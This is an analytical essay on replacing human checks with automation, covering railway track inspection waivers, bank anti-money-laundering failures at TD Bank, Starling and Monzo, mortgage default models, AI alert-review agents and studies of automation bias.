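A track geometry measurement system uses lasers and other sensors on a railcar or locomotive to measure the position of the rails. It records gauge (the distance between the two rails), alignment (whether they bend sideways), profile (dips and humps) and crosslevel (whether one rail is higher than the other).

Inspectors walk the track or drive along it in a truck with retractable rail wheels. They can notice bad geometry, and they also examine switches, joints, fasteners, ties (the beams under the rails) and ballast (the crushed stone under the ties), and look for blocked drains and washouts. TTD, a federation of transport unions, counts 17 regulated types of defect that the machines can't detect.

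In The Gazette's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce track safety inspections*, Mike Rush of the Association of American Railroads (AAR) argues that the machines detect the symptoms of failing ties and ballast, because the failure will change the track geometry. That is often true, but the change can take time. During an FRA field test, an inspector spotted ballast washing away near a broken drainage pipe, which the geometry system had not detected. The damage might eventually have changed the geometry, but the risk of a derailment would have grown in the meantime.

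### From the test programmes to the waiver

In 2018 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) let the large freight railways test automated inspections combined with fewer visual ones. BNSF, one of the largest, began with 1,348 miles of track and got permission for 4,635 more in 2021 (Stephens, 2024, *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection*). The FRA refused a further expansion in 2022 because an advisory committee of railways, unions and suppliers was still studying the question. The committee never agreed, and in June 2024 a federal appeals court ordered the FRA to let BNSF expand.

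According to the Federal Railroad Administration's decision letter (2025), several railways in the test programmes never reduced visual inspections below the legal minimum. Their results can show the effect of adding automated inspections, but not the effect of cutting visual inspections below that minimum.

In April 2025 the AAR asked for an industry-wide waiver, and the FRA granted part of what it wanted.

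| | AAR's request | Waiver of 5 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections (normally twice a week) | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Machine inspections | Monthly | Monthly |
| Time to deal with a defect the machine finds | 72 hours, or 48 if serious | 24 hours, or at once if serious |
| Return to normal visual inspections | After two months over a limit | The next week |

The waiver sets two limits on the number of geometry defects the machine finds per 100 miles tested. The rate may not exceed 2.0 for defects that would require trains to slow down by at least one speed class, or 0.1 for defects that would require a drop of two or more classes. A railway that exceeds either limit must return to twice-weekly inspections until both rates are back within the limits. The railway must also report its inspections, defects and derailments every month, and the FRA publishes the reports with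 its own analysis.

The Federal Railroad Administration also prohibits a railway from imposing a speed restriction just before the machine arrives, to reduce the number of defects, and then lifting it without repairing anything.

The waiver lasts five years. After the first year, the agency will consider whether to allow even fewer visual inspections. TTD opposes any reduction but considers this waiver's terms stronger than those of BNSF's earlier one.

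An automatic return to human checks is a good safeguard, but it works only if the railway still employs enough inspectors to double their rounds at a few days' notice. The waiver doesn't set a minimum number of inspectors.

### How the limits work in practice

A limit of 0.1 per 100 miles allows one serious defect for every 1,000 miles tested. The strictness of this limit depends on how a railway groups its routes, because the railway calculates a separate rate for each group.

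Union Pacific divided about 2,198 miles of track into ten groups. One serious defect in a monthly run would put an average group over the limit. Three of the railroad's routes exceeded the limit in the first month, according to *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026), a letter from the track workers' union, BMWED.

CSX started using the waiver on 1 July 2026 and put all 4,516 miles of its waiver track into one group. It could have four serious defects in a single run, all on the same stretch, without exceeding the limit. BMWED's *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026) cites CSX figures showing that in April, before the waiver was in use, the machines found 60 geometry defects in 26,730 miles of testing, or 0.22 per 100 miles. That rate could rise almost ninefold before CSX had to restore any inspections.

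The limits can also penalise a railway for using better inspection equipment. If a new system detects 75% of geometry defects instead of 50%, the measured defect rate rises by half although the track is no worse. The waiver sets technical standards for the equipment, but a railway close to a limit has little reason to exceed those standards.

### BNSF's figures and the union's objection

BNSF argued that machines are far better than people at finding geometry defects. The Gazette reports that over two years of testing, visual inspections found 0.01 defects per 100 miles, compared with 4.54 on routes that combined the machine with fewer visual inspections. If BNSF used the waiver's method of counting defects, 4.54 would be more than twice the limit.

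The 0.01 figure appears to cover only geometry defects. In an earlier filing that Stephens quotes, BNSF said its inspectors had found 4,796 geometry defects in 39.2 million miles, which is also about 0.01 per 100 miles.

BMWED agrees that the machines find more geometry defects, but objects that most of the defects inspectors find are of other kinds. The railways' filings, as summarised by BMWED, support both claims. The table shows data from before each railway started under the new waiver.

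| | Defects found by inspectors | Of which geometry | Defects found by machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF | 7,142 | 156 | 719 |
| Union Pacific | 645 | 16 | 35 |
| CSX | 252 | 0 | 60 |

At BNSF, inspectors found ten times as many defects as the machine, but about 98% of those were not geometry defects. The machine found more than four times as many geometry defects as the inspectors did. BMWED's better-known claim, that machines can't detect 74% of defects, may refer to types of defect rather than individual defects (17 of 23 types would be 74%).

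These totals don't reflect how serious each defect was. Union Pacific's *What Data Shows About Modern Track Inspections and Rail Safety* (2026) reports that routine maintenance could safely deal with 96% of the defects its inspectors found on waiver routes. If that applies to all of the more than 2,100 conditions they have found since March, about 85 needed more urgent attention. The machine found just over 200 geometry defects in the same period. Some machine findings are also wrong. At CSX, inspectors couldn't find a third of the machine-reported defects they went to verify.

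### Testing people and machines on the same track

Counts of defects found don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many defects were there. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Quantification of the Sensitivity of Two Prevalent Track Inspection Systems* (2017) describes an attempt to measure detection rates. The agency's inspectors and a geometry system checked about 24 miles of track in Virginia and Texas, with four inspectors and four machine runs at each site. Experts removed apparent false alarms from the machine's output, and an independent consultant examined the track to establish where the real problems were.

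These average detection rates come from the study's results for each participant.

| Problem | Machine | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Anything needing maintenance | 14% | 39% |
| Anything safety-critical | 36% | 44% |
| Maintenance problems involving geometry | 36% | 46% |
| Safety-critical problems involving geometry | 50% | 44% |

Averaged across the four categories, the machine missed 66% of problems and the inspectors missed 57%. On the Texas track, the best inspector found 63% of the places that needed maintenance and the worst found 20%.

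The study gives false-alarm rates of 0.7% for the machine and 8% for the inspectors, but the second figure is misleadingly high because it includes flags in the safety-critical categories where the inspector had found a real but less urgent problem. If we count only flags where nothing needed maintenance, the inspectors' rate was about 3%.

These results are hard to reconcile with BNSF's. People in the test were nearly as good as the machine at finding safety-critical geometry problems, but in BNSF's records the machine found about 450 times as many geometry defects per mile as people did.

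The test probably favoured people over the machine. Its "geometry" problems included places with other visible damage, and the machine rode on a light truck, which doesn't press the rails down as a loaded train does. The inspectors also knew that researchers were counting their misses. BNSF's figure covers only what inspectors recorded during ordinary work, when they may rarely stop to measure the track. Inspectors therefore seem to have been far worse at finding geometry problems in ordinary work than a test would suggest.

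### What the limits cannot reveal

Based on the test's figures, an inspector notices 44% of safety-critical problems on each trip. If each trip is an independent chance to notice a new problem, the problem goes unnoticed for an average of 6 days with two inspections a week, 12 days with one a week, and 27 days with the two a month that the AAR wanted. Problems that are hard to see go unnoticed for longer.

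The monthly machine run partly makes up for this if the problem is bad track geometry. It helps little with a damaged switch unless inspectors use the time they save to look more carefully. Norfolk Southern says this happened in its 18-month test, and that results improved even in areas the machine doesn't cover.

If the opposite happened, the waiver's limits wouldn't show it, because both cover only geometry defects. If ten new problems of other kinds appeared on a route each week, halving the inspections would raise the number not yet noticed from about 9 to about 18, but the two defect rates would stay the same.

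The monthly reports include the number of problems inspectors find, but this number might hardly change either. Once the backlog had settled at its new level, inspectors would still find about ten problems a week, but they would find them later than before.

Union Pacific's inspectors found 645 defects in the baseline data and about 610 in the first month under the waiver, when BMWED says visual inspections had fallen to once a week. Those numbers could mean that each defect waited longer for repair, or that Union Pacific cut its inspections very little. The number of defects per inspection would be more informative, because it rises as the backlog grows. Checks by the FRA's own inspectors would help too, and the agency can pause a railway's waiver if their findings differ significantly from the railway's.

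### Results so far

Union Pacific started using the waiver in March 2026, BNSF in April, CSX in July and Norfolk Southern in August. By September, Union Pacific had recorded no derailments caused by track defects on its waiver routes. BMWED counted three derailments on those routes in just over a month, but the two counts are consistent if those three had other causes. Zero in a little over five months is weak evidence of a low rate of track-defect derailments, since it is statistically compatible with a long-run rate of nearly seven a year.

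Union Pacific also says it inspects more often than the waiver requires. Its inspections covered more than 29,000 track miles in June. If these were all visual inspections of the waiver routes, Union Pacific inspected each mile about three times a week, more often than under the old rule. The Federal Railroad Administration warns that data from a railway that doesn't reduce visual inspections can't show that reducing them is safe.

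Four trains derailed on a Norfolk Southern line in Altoona, Pennsylvania, in 2026, two of them after the waiver took effect. Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) reports that the railway had not reduced visual inspections in the area, so fewer inspections can't explain the derailments.

BNSF's southern routes should be a better test, because BMWED has confirmation that visual inspections there fell to once a week. But BNSF's first report left out derailments, according to BMWED, and listed more than 1,000 miles that the machine had not tested. CSX declined to collect optional data on whether the machines find defects earlier, reduce injuries or improve efficiency, the benefits the AAR claimed when it asked for the waiver.

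### Defects that BNSF chose not to look for

Cameras could cover some of what geometry systems miss. Jefferies (2026), the AAR's president, told the US Senate that BNSF's camera system, THOR, finds broken rails and broken joint bars. But a railway may not want to find everything its cameras could detect.

At a conference in January 2026, Matthew Keller, BNSF's general director of rail, discussed load-bearing defects, in which a piece of metal gets stuck between the rail and the plate supporting it. Keller said BNSF has thousands of them and could "very easily" train its system to find them. "We are intentionally not going down the path of trying to find these," he said, because each one would require trains to slow to 25 miles per hour. Murphy, who reported the remarks for the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism, notes that such defects can cause a rail to fail suddenly, according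 to the FRA's defect manual.

BNSF replied that these were Keller's personal views. It said the system would need significant further development to find the defects reliably, and that the company was concentrating on defects it considers riskier. It also said it follows the rule to either repair load-bearing defects or slow trains down.

Human inspection had a similar weakness. In 2024 the FRA found that BNSF's inspectors often left load-bearing and other defects out of their reports and seemed reluctant to record anything that would require a speed restriction. BNSF says it has since changed how it evaluates inspectors.

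The earlier cost formula includes only the price of the check when a real error is found, but finding a track defect also delays trains. Suppose slowing trains for one defect costs $5,000, and one in 1,000 such defects would otherwise cause a $20 million derailment. Finding each defect then prevents $20,000 of expected harm, but a railway that bears less than a quarter of that harm saves money by not looking. If only one in 10,000 would cause a derailment, the expected harm is $2,000, which is less than the cost of slowing trains.

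Keller's view is closer to the second case. Keller told the Howard Center that BNSF has no data linking these defects to broken rails or derailments. Training the cameras to find the defects would be one way to collect that data.

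## Financial compliance: enforcement cases and loan data

Banks, like railways, have a legal duty to look for problems that mostly hurt other people. A bank that misses money laundering may lose nothing unless a regulator notices, and every suspicious payment it finds costs money to investigate. Software has to do most of the checking because there are too many payments for people to read. The U.S. Department of Justice's criminal charges in *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024) imply that TD Bank's American business handled about 16 billion transactions in just over six years.

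### From rule to report

Banks run three main checks. First, when somebody opens an account, the bank confirms who the customer is, for example by comparing a selfie video with a passport photo, and should ask what the account is for. The second check, sanctions screening, compares customers' names with government lists of people and companies whose money banks must freeze or refuse. Names can be spelled in several ways, so the software also looks for near matches. The third, transaction monitoring, applies rules to payments after the account is open.

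One of TD's rules flagged personal accounts that received two or more transfers totaling at least $10,000 within five business days, according to the *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau. Suppose a customer receives $4,000, $3,500 and $3,000 in one week. The software creates an alert, and an analyst reviews the account. If the customer is buying a house and the money came from relatives, the analyst closes the alert. If the money came from strangers and went abroad the next morning, the analyst passes the case to an investigator. An investigator who finds no reasonable explanation files a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, generally within 30 days of the bank first detecting the facts.

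### Why most alerts are false

Most alerts are false because few customers are criminals. Suppose a bank has a million accounts and launderers use 500 of them. Each month its rules flag 60% of the 500 and 1% of the rest, and an analyst spends half an hour on each alert. The table compares this with two ways to reduce the work. In the last row, software closes 80% of the false alerts before an analyst sees them, but also wrongly closes 5% of the real ones.

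| | Alerts that analysts read | Laundering accounts among them | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 10,295 | 300 | 3% |
| Higher threshold | 4,223 | 225 | 5% |
| Original rules, software closes some alerts | 2,284 | 285 | 12% |

The original rules require about 34 analysts, and the higher threshold requires only 14. Managers see this saving in the next budget, and the share of correct alerts goes up. But the bank misses another 75 laundering accounts and may never find out about them.

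In this example, closing alerts by machine catches more laundering accounts than raising the threshold, as long as the software wrongly closes fewer than a quarter of the real cases. The share it wrongly closes is hard to know, because the bank learns of a wrongly closed case only if somebody looks at it again.

### TD Bank

TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to breaking US money-laundering law. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* reports a criminal settlement of $1.8 billion, and ABA Banking Journal's *Anti-money laundering* reports a total of $3.1 billion, including other agencies' penalties.

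From January 2018 to April 2024, TD's software did not monitor 92% of transactions, worth $18.3 trillion, or 74% of the total value. It left out nearly all domestic payments through the automated clearing house, the network that carries wages and bills, as well as most cheques and transfers between TD accounts. Many of the unmonitored payments were low-risk, and on average they were about a quarter the size of monitored ones.

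Employees had pointed out these gaps for years. In 2012 staff proposed a rule for clearing-house payments, and an executive rejected it. In 2017 TD introduced Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, and three years later added it to two rules written for wire transfers. These rules flagged transfers of about $10,000 within five days, but Zelle customers could send only $10,000 in 30 days. The U.S. Department of Justice concludes that the rules targeted activity that "effectively could not occur through Zelle." In about 2011 TD also switched off several rules on large cash deposits by businesses, intending to adjust them, and left them off until late 2022.

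The main reason seems to have been the cost of reading alerts. TD expected each department to keep its budget flat, a policy it called the "flat cost paradigm". It spent less on money-laundering controls in the US in 2021 than in 2018, while profits rose by about 26%. When staff reviewed the list of high-risk countries, managers approved only changes that would not increase the number of false alerts. According to FinCEN, adding every high-risk country to the cash-machine rules would have raised monthly alerts by more than 250%.

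Even with so few payments monitored, the analysts fell behind, and in 2018 their backlog passed 70,000 alerts. The head of the programme responded in part by looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor". New staff, overtime and contractors cleared the backlog by 2020, but in 2022 staffing fell below its 2020 level while alerts kept rising.

TD's files contain little evidence that software displaced people. The bank seems never to have built an adequate check, human or automated, for most of the unmonitored payments, and its analysts received too many alerts. In 2023 it tested a replacement system that covered far more transactions and estimated that the work would require almost three times as many staff, so its flat budget had depended on leaving most payments unchecked.

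The files also show that human checks can be unreliable. Da Ying Sze laundered more than $470 million through TD, sometimes depositing over $1 million in cash in a day, and gave branch employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. TD produced a monthly report on its largest cash customers, and an analyst highlighted a company linked to Sze. The only response from the officer in charge of compliance was to ask for the report quarterly instead of monthly.

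But employees sometimes caught what the software missed. In 2021 an analyst investigated possible human trafficking that another employee had reported by hand. Many of the accounts had used Zelle or similar services, but the software had flagged none of that activity. A bank that kept only the employees who review the software's alerts would lose referrals like this one.

### Starling Bank

Starling, a British bank that operates through a phone app and has no branches, grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. In September 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK regulator, fined it £28,959,426. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), Starling's software compared individual customers only with people on the UK sanctions list who were British citizens or residents. These were 39 of the 3,088 people listed, or about 1%.

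The gap was probably somewhat less serious than that percentage suggests, because a listed person who lives in Britain is more likely to apply to a British bank than one who has never been there. Still, Starling found that at least one sanctioned person had opened an account.

The fault lasted from July 2017 to January 2023. For the last seven months the system produced no sanctions alerts for individual customers, and nobody noticed, because Starling didn't report alert numbers to its managers. Starling also had no record of ever testing the system. A bank that gets no alerts may have no sanctioned customers or may have broken software, and it needs a test to tell which.

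The FCA had described much the same gap to Starling in March 2021. It wrote that the bank's policy was to screen against British, European, UN and American lists, but that in practice the software looked only for people with known links to the UK. Hollnagel's distinction between work as imagined and work as done applies to this software, because anyone who had read the policy would have badly overestimated what it was checking.

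When Starling fixed the fault and screened its 3.5 million active customers again, the software produced about 48,000 alerts for staff to review. At five minutes each, the reviews would take 4,000 hours. A separate review of four million past payments produced almost 800,000 alerts, or one for every five payments, and found some possible breaches of sanctions. Full coverage would have required far more human work than Starling had ever been set up to do.

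The fine also covered Starling's breach of a 2021 agreement not to open accounts for high-risk customers while it improved its controls. The bank opened 54,359 such accounts. The engineers who had to change the software didn't know about the agreement. Starling earned about £900,000 from these customers, so without a fine it would have made money from the breach.

### Monzo

Monzo, another British app-based bank, required applicants to send a selfie video and photo identification, and to pass a check of their name, date of birth and address against credit agency records. In early 2019 it stopped requiring them to pass the records check. Customers were then able to open accounts using Buckingham Palace, 10 Downing Street and Monzo's own office as their addresses, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025), which fined the bank £21,091,300.

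Monzo had concluded that the address test didn't reliably indicate criminal behaviour, because about 20% of its existing customers had failed it. But 47% of the customers it considered higher risk had failed too. By those figures, customers who failed were about three and a half times as likely to be in the higher-risk group as those who passed. Failing the test was therefore a poor reason to reject an applicant but could have been a good reason to look more closely. That takes staff time, and Monzo wanted people to be able to open accounts quickly and advertised that it didn't verify addresses.

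The anti-money-laundering guidance at the time didn't require an address check. But Monzo's own policy was to serve only people living in the UK, and without the check it couldn't tell whether it was following that policy. It restored the check in July 2020.

Monzo also never asked customers how they planned to use their accounts. It expected transaction monitoring to make up for this. But a deposit of £8,000 may be normal for a builder and strange for a student, and software can't distinguish the two cases without information about the account holder. The FCA had raised this problem in 2017. It later found that inexperienced or poorly trained staff were doing some of the main monitoring work, with too little guidance on how to investigate an alert.

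A 2018 test had already suggested that criminals were getting through. Monzo compared 69,685 customers with a fraud database shared by British firms, and 8.7% matched. Monzo didn't start using the database to check new customers until July 2020. By then, outside data also indicated that its accounts were receiving more than their share of fraudulent payments.

Monzo's case is closer to displacement than TD's or Starling's, but the check it removed was cheap and automated. Its process had never included questions about account use, and monitoring staff had to compensate for both gaps without being prepared for it.

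### Why fines do not give a failure rate

The fine on Monzo was the FCA's tenth in four years on a bank for weak financial crime controls. To calculate a failure rate from these fines, we would need to know how many banks used similar checks and how many of those checks failed. Regulators investigate the banks they are already worried about, so the published cases are much worse than average. But Starling's fault went unnoticed for more than five years, and other banks may have undiscovered faults.

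The FCA's 2021 review of six app-based and other new banks, including Starling and Monzo, is slightly more informative. At least two of the six were later fined. That is a high proportion, but the sample is very small, the FCA didn't choose it at random, and Monzo was already under restrictions. The review also found that most of the six didn't collect customers' income and occupation, so Monzo was not unusual in knowing little about its customers.

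Enforcement files also don't show what would have happened with more human checking. If TD had employed twice as many analysts, it might have caught Sze, or the extra analysts might have spent their time on other alerts. To estimate what a human check was worth, researchers need many similar cases in which people checked some more carefully than others. Mortgage lending provides roughly this kind of data.

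### Default models and the people behind the data

Economists divide what a lender learns about a borrower into hard and soft information. Hard information is facts that anyone can verify later, such as a credit score or a tax return. Soft information is what a loan officer notices but can't easily prove, such as signs that the borrower may lose their job or that somebody has inflated the value of the house.

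American lenders securitised (sold to investors) under 30% of their riskier, "subprime" mortgages in 1995 and over 80% in 2006. Investors could see only the hard information, and they bore most of the loss if a borrower stopped paying. Lenders therefore had less reason to spend money on gathering other information.

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, measured how much of the variation in lenders' interest rates could be explained by the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. The share rose from 3% in 1997 to almost 50% in 2006. Lenders seem to have been setting rates more by formula and less by judgement.

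The researchers then built a statistical model to predict defaults, using loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders kept more of the risk. The model predicted too few defaults for later loans. Its errors grew as securitisation spread and were largest where soft information mattered most, among borrowers with low scores, small deposits or little paperwork.

Suppose, for example, that 100 people with the same credit score apply for a loan, and 15 of them would default. Loan officers interview them all and turn away ten of the 15, along with ten sound borrowers. The lender makes 80 loans and five default, so a model trained on these loans predicts that about 6% of people with that score will default. The lender then relies on the model and stops the interviews. It lends to all of the next 100 similar applicants, and 15 default, because the model's estimate was accurate only while loan officers were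 screening applicants.

Falling house prices also caused defaults in those years, and could explain some of the pattern. But the model underpredicted defaults even for loans made from 2001 to 2004, when prices were rising. About half of the error remained after Rajan and colleagues repeatedly updated the model and accounted for changes in house prices. They also fitted a model to the earliest loans with little paperwork and tested it on loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitisation had spread so far. Its average error was close to zero, so the later errors didn't arise simply because the model was predicting the future.

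The published version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), describes the lenders' behaviour a little differently. Lenders had a reason to make loans that looked good on the characteristics reported to investors, even when they knew other things that suggested a worse borrower. So some may have had the soft information and ignored it.

A bank can lose soft information without removing any staff. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) studied a bank that gave some loan officers an incentive to bring in more business. These officers made 31% more loans and gave more weight to hard information. The approved borrowers looked the same on paper as before, but their default rate rose by 24%, and the bank's default model stopped working.

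### Defaults around a credit score of 620

A more direct estimate comes from comparing borrowers with almost identical credit scores. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, used data on more than a million home loans from 2001 to 2006. Investors were wary of borrowers who scored below 620. A two-point difference in score barely affects how likely a borrower is to repay, but a lender could sell a loan to someone who scored 621 more easily than a loan to someone who scored 619.

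Among loans with little paperwork, lenders sold more than twice as many with credit scores just above 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 were more likely to default within two years, by about 0.5 to 1 percentage points on an average rate of 5%, although their higher scores should have made them very slightly safer. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders had checked these borrowers less carefully because they expected to sell the loans.

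An earlier version of the paper (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2008) also made the comparison for borrowers who had fully documented their income and assets. For these loans, sales jumped at a score of 600. Lenders again sold about twice as many loans above that score as below it, but default rates did not differ significantly. If the documents already contain most of what a loan officer could find out, a less careful officer does less damage.

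Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, offer another explanation. In the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large government-sponsored buyers of mortgages, told lenders to examine borrowers below certain credit scores more closely, and lenders built those cut-offs into their software. On this account, 620 is one of those cut-offs, and lenders would have relaxed their checks above it whether or not they planned to sell the loan.

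Keys and colleagues' main data contained only loans that lenders had sold, so it couldn't show whether the chance of a sale changed at 620. Bubb and Kaufman used data that also included loans lenders had kept. The number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620 and 660, but the share of loans sold didn't.

Keys and colleagues replied that this analysis mixed two separate markets, loans that the government-sponsored companies might buy and loans that only private investors would buy. Bubb and Kaufman found that at least 18% of the loans in one of their samples had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. They also found a jump in defaults without a jump in sales among very large loans, which only private investors bought. Their published paper, *Securitization and moral hazard* (Bubb and Kaufman, 2014), concludes that the cut-offs can't show how selling loans affects checking.

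The debate is unresolved. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) used data on both sold and retained loans and still found that securitisation affected lenders' checks on subprime borrowers with little paperwork.

Both sides think that lenders checked borrowers above 620 less carefully, and both find more defaults there. They disagree about what caused the lighter checking, but that matters less for judging the effect of reduced human checking. The size of the effect is less certain. Bubb and Kaufman point out that the amount of paperwork a lender demands is part of its checking, so studying only loans with little paperwork can bias the estimate.

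The figures also suggest that the careful check was not very precise. Suppose a lender makes 100 loans just below the line, of which 5% default, and 200 just above it, of which 5.5% to 6% default. The extra 100 loans include six or seven defaults. If closer checking would have stopped all the extra loans, it would have turned away more than 90 people who kept up their payments for at least two years. This calculation is rough because the doubling applies only to loans that lenders sold, and some of these borrowers may have defaulted later. Whether the lighter check was a mistake depends on how much a default costs compared with the profit on a sound loan.

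### AI agents that review alerts

Software companies now offer AI agents to do the analyst's part of transaction monitoring. An agent can collect a customer's records, look for an innocent explanation, write a summary and recommend what to do. If it only recommends, a person still makes each decision, although perhaps with less care. If it can close alerts itself, people see only the alerts it passes on.

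In these cases, regulators penalised the banks for leaving things out of their checks, failing to test systems and employing too few trained people. They did not object to automation itself. The U.S. Department of Justice calls an effective automated monitoring system "necessary" for a bank of TD's size, and the FCA lists new banks' quick, automated identity checks as good practice. Regulators will probably ask a bank that uses agents what the agents examine, how it tested them and who is responsible for their mistakes.

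A perfect agent at TD would have cleared the backlog but still not seen most of the bank's transactions, because it would have reviewed only what the rules flagged. The strongest argument for agents is that they could make better coverage affordable. Suppose the bank in the earlier example lowers its threshold so that the rules flag 80% of laundering accounts and 4% of the others. That produces more than 40,000 alerts, far too many for 34 analysts. If software with the same error rates as before closes most of them, analysts read only 8,376, fewer than under the original rules, and 380 laundering accounts reach them instead of 300. Even if the software wrongly closed a fifth of the flagged laundering accounts, 320 would reach an analyst.

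The bank gets this benefit only if it spends the savings on coverage. It could instead keep its old rules and dismiss most of the analysts. TD's managers refused changes that would have increased the number of alerts, and cheaper reviews would have weakened their reason for refusing. But a manager whose main goal is to keep the budget flat may prefer to use the savings to cut it.

Agents don't have to be very good to match some existing human checks. TD employees complained that contractors hired to reduce the backlog did "sub-par, shoddy, and incompetent work". An agent that reads every alert properly might well do better than an exhausted team with a backlog of 70,000 alerts.

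The number of alerts closed and hours saved are common but unreliable measures of an agent's success, because an agent can close 80% of alerts and save thousands of hours even if it closes the wrong ones. Agreement with analysts' past decisions is better evidence, but hurried analysts may have closed real cases, and an agent that copied them would score well. The most useful measure is the share of real cases that the agent wrongly closes. Measuring this requires skilled people to investigate a sample of closed alerts without knowing what the agent decided.

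Testing an agent on old files can also repeat the mistake in the default models. Suppose analysts used to phone customers about unusual payments and write down the answers. An agent tested on those files can use those answers. If the bank then dismisses the analysts and nobody makes the calls, the agent will have less information than it had in the test, and its accuracy may fall.

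## How automated checks change the people who still check

A bank that keeps its analysts after buying an AI agent may still lose some of their checking. Suppose the agent recommends closing an alert about a customer who received money from strangers and sent it abroad the next morning. An analyst could let the case through for any of these reasons:

- The analyst notices the transfer abroad but closes the alert anyway, because the agent recommended it. This is automation bias.
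- The analyst trusts the agent enough to skip the payment history, and never sees the transfer.
- After years of relying on the agent, the analyst no longer recognises the pattern, even with the agent switched off and plenty of time to look.

Automation bias, reduced effort and lost skill need different remedies. Hiding the agent's recommendation until the analyst has formed a view may reduce automation bias, and a lighter workload may restore effort, but neither brings back a lost skill. It is often hard to tell which problem an organisation has, as with the code reviewers who grew more lenient towards agents' work.

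### Following wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a well-known experiment on automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They were given suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had invented the product. To build trust, the researchers made every suggestion correct for the first ten mammograms. They then gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the other 40.

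| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group of radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment doesn't show how much harm a real product would do, because it compares wrong suggestions with right ones and not with unaided reading. Part of the gap in accuracy is therefore the help radiologists got from the right suggestions. Radiologists who used a real tool with this many errors for months might also learn to distrust it.

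In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, looking for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, the share that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% without AI to 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among the most experienced. Each of these percentages comes from only 30 readings.

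When a partial automated check doesn't flag an item, people may assume the item is sound. This is a more serious risk than following a false alarm, which leads to unnecessary tests. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 2010 research review which found that people, including experts, miss problems that an imperfect aid fails to flag. Training and instructions had not prevented this.

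### Ignoring good advice

People can also give a machine too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients, sometimes with predictions from an academic AI model published in 2019. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers treated the averaged opinion of five chest specialists as the correct answer.

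By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average, and it slowed them down by 4%. They did take the predictions into account, moving their own estimates about 18% closer to them. Their accuracy improved when the AI gave a condition a very low probability and got worse when its prediction was uncertain, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

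Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. In their statistical model, radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of only 0.26, compared with 0.88 for their own, which is the opposite of automation bias. The radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray. Suppose a faint shadow makes a radiologist think there is a 30% chance of disease, and the same shadow leads the AI to estimate 40%. The AI's estimate adds little new information, so a radiologist who treats it as independent will raise their own estimate more than the evidence justifies.

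These results are compatible with those of Dratsch and colleagues, who measured the effect of wrong advice. A radiologist who moves part of the way towards every suggestion will gain too little from good ones and still be misled by bad ones. The NHS arbitrators who overruled correct AI flags may also have given the software too little weight in some cases.

The researchers also calculated who should decide whether an X-ray shows a cloudy area in the lungs. If missing one costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. Even if a miss is extremely expensive, radiologists should be involved in only about half of the cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction. This conclusion depends on the mistakes radiologists make when combining the evidence. If training could correct those mistakes, radiologists should read many more cases with the AI's help.

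### Putting in less effort

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measured effort as well as accuracy in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2026, first released in 2025). They paid people recruited online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. Each statement came with a probability that it was true, estimated by GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. Participants could look things up and earned 35 cents for every correct answer.

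People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI estimated a 100% chance that it was true than when it estimated a 50% chance. In the second stage, where some statements came without the AI's estimate, showing the estimate reduced the average time per statement from 48 seconds to 45 and the share of statements for which people used outside sources from 69% to 63%.

Some of this reduction in effort is sensible, because researching a question that the AI has already answered reliably adds little. The loss of effort did little damage to accuracy in this experiment, but it can do more. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which more precise AI predictions reduced effort by nearly 40%, and people made better decisions with a less precise AI.

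Overconfidence was a bigger problem for the fact-checkers. When they rated a statement as certainly false, it was true 29% of the time. They would have done better to copy the AI whenever it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%. Between those figures, their own judgment improved on the AI's. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, for example, they were right 62% of the time.

The researchers conclude that the AI should decide the cases where it is confident and leave the rest to people. They tested this in the second stage.

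| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People decide without AI | 68.9% |
| People decide after seeing the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
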